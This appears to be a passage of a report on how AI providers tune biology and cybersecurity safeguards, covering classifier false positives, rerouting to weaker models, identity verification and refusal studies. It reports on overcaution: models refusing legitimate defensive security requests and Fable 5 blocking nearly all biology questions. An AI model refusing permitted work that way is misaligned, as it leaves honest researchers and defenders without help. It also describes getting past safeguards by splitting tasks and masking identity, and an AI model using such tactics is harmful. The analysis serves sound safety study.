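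Providers act on repeated flags, though usually not with a permanent ban. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the company may temporarily withdraw access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may block only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may block the whole organisation. Customers can appeal before the seven-day suspension ends.

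*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar system in OpenAI's coding agent, which can send all of an account's requests to a less capable model after repeated flags. Users had reported dozens of false positives. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer complains of being warned during ordinary software work without being told which prompt was responsible. A fuller explanation would help honest users avoid another warning, but it would also help attackers work out what to change.

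### Biology: how wide is the target?

The most harmful details of biological and chemical weapons have few ordinary uses, so a classifier that blocks only those details affects few honest users. The research around them is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

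When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Silicon Canals complained that this happened even when a user asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease). Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Most of the original interruptions were therefore avoidable and did not result from real overlap between health questions and weapons work. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more attacks, although Anthropic says the classifier still generally detects harmful and dual-use research.

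Professional researchers gained much less. Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

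### Cybersecurity: the same code on both sides

Defenders have to study attacks and often carry them out on their own systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads models to refuse legitimate requests, using 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, with vague answers counted as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% for those about analysing malware, but zero for those about reading logs.

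The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. The difference may reflect what the students were asking for as well as how they phrased it. A better-controlled comparison tested claims of permission, such as students saying they were on the defending team. The models refused 21.8% of requests with such claims, but only 13.7% after the researchers removed the claims and kept the tasks the same.

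Anyone can type such a claim, so it is a surface feature, and a safeguard that trusted it would be easy to defeat. But these models were more likely to refuse a user who made one, so honest students were less likely to get help if they explained themselves.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have drawn similar complaints. In a CSO article that appears on longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said Fable 5's safeguards had sent routine incident-response and forensic tasks to a weaker model. These were early tests by one person.

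Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. It prohibits activities such as writing ransomware or hiding from security software, which help attackers far more than defenders. It considers software repair and log analysis benign. The two categories in between are low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The code doesn't show who is doing high-risk work or under what authorisation, which is what Anthropic says separates legitimate work from harmful work.

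Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" to make harmful ones less likely to slip through. A dispute in June 2026 shows how this can affect honest users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Before restoring access, it trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

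Anthropic's tests had found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. The new classifier therefore blocked almost nothing that attackers couldn't get from other models, but it interrupted honest programmers more often.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions per session by the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool. The drop came partly from a more precise classifier and partly from Anthropic allowing users to look for software flaws. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5, according to its system card.

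### Doing something milder than refusing

A provider can tolerate more false alarms if each one does less harm. The least disruptive response to a flagged exchange is another check. In the example above, the first stage of Anthropic's production cascade would pass about 550,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges to a second classifier, which can check them without the user losing anything. OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a check may delay an answer, which then continues if it is safe. Delay matters more when an agent is working on a long task. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

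Another option is to send the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The user gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic's results for the two give a rough idea of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, with a weaker model completing the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap could be larger or smaller in everyday work, depending on how much of it resembles hacking or biology.

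Rerouting also makes it harder for outsiders to measure what a model can do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their own questions because Anthropic required that all users' prompts and answers be kept for 30 days. Anthropic uses these records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives, so honest users give up some privacy for a more accurate safeguard.

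A provider can also give partial help. Safe-completions do this by leaving dangerous details out of an answer. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which customers receive a finished product, such as a security alert or a suggested fix, and cannot instruct the model directly. They can benefit from the flaws Mythos finds but cannot ask it for an exploit. Some risk remains because an attacker can sometimes work out an exploit from a fix, as Anthropic notes elsewhere. This approach also doesn't suit a tester who needs the exploit itself.

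### Checking who is asking

Those testers need a way to show that their work is legitimate. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let a small group of organisations that protect critical software use Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models. Members later received Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with automated identity checks for individuals. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for those who passed further checks. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." But verified users still may not steal data, create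 malware or run destructive tests, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

Passing an identity check does not always get a defender much more help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives results for requests involving advanced security work, such as developing chains of exploits:

| Access | Model | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
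| Daybreak Blue, for verified defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards | 2% |
| Daybreak Red, which requires separate approval | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Removing the external safeguards barely changed the result, presumably because Sol's training still made it refuse. Daybreak Blue may help more with simpler tasks. The figures don't show how well the checks keep attackers out.

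Determined users can hide who they are. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, and individual requests could look legitimate. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes combining identity checks with monitoring, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Monitoring is needed to detect a vetted scientist who gradually turns to misuse, and identity checks are needed to establish who is responsible.

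Providers also use less formal evidence about accounts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company considers "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocking, and OpenAI makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. Such evidence can make flags much more likely to be correct. Suppose risky accounts send 10,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges but half of the 100 attacks. A detector that caught those 50 attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of the group's harmless exchanges would raise about 500 false alarms, so about 9% of its flags would be correct. But honest people in that group would get very poor service and might not know why.

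### Is the content still worth checking?

One view is that content features are useless in cybersecurity because attackers' and defenders' requests overlap too much. Campbell and colleagues argue that a model cannot tell attackers from defenders by the meaning of their requests alone, and has to consider intent and authorisation.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give more weight to a request's content because attackers can lie about intent. They show that three leading models refused a request when it had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the requested actions were identical. They propose ignoring the stated purpose and rating how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the attack requires, how much the answer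 would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

Programs that start automatically are common on Windows, but setting one up on a certain type of network device is unusual and harder to detect. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate the second as riskier. Their framework relies on ratings from experts, who sometimes disagreed. It also judges one request at a time, so an attacker could evade it by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues suggest using it alongside identity checks.

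This combination answers much of the objection about overlap. Suppose exploit code appears in every attack and in one harmless exchange in 1,000. A detector that recognised it would reduce the 10 million exchanges to about 10,100, including all 100 attacks. Exploit code would be a poor reason to refuse any of these requests, since about 99% are harmless, but detecting it would let the provider verify users in only 0.1% of exchanges instead of all of them. If verification cleared 95% of the honest requests and none of the attacks, 500 honest requests would remain alongside the 100 attacks, so about 17% of the remaining requests would be attacks.

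Even a reliable identity check doesn't establish whose system a request concerns, so a verified tester can still attack a company that never agreed to a test. OpenAI therefore advises customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare each proposed action with the approved scope of the work, deny anything unauthorised, and ask a person about ambiguous cases.
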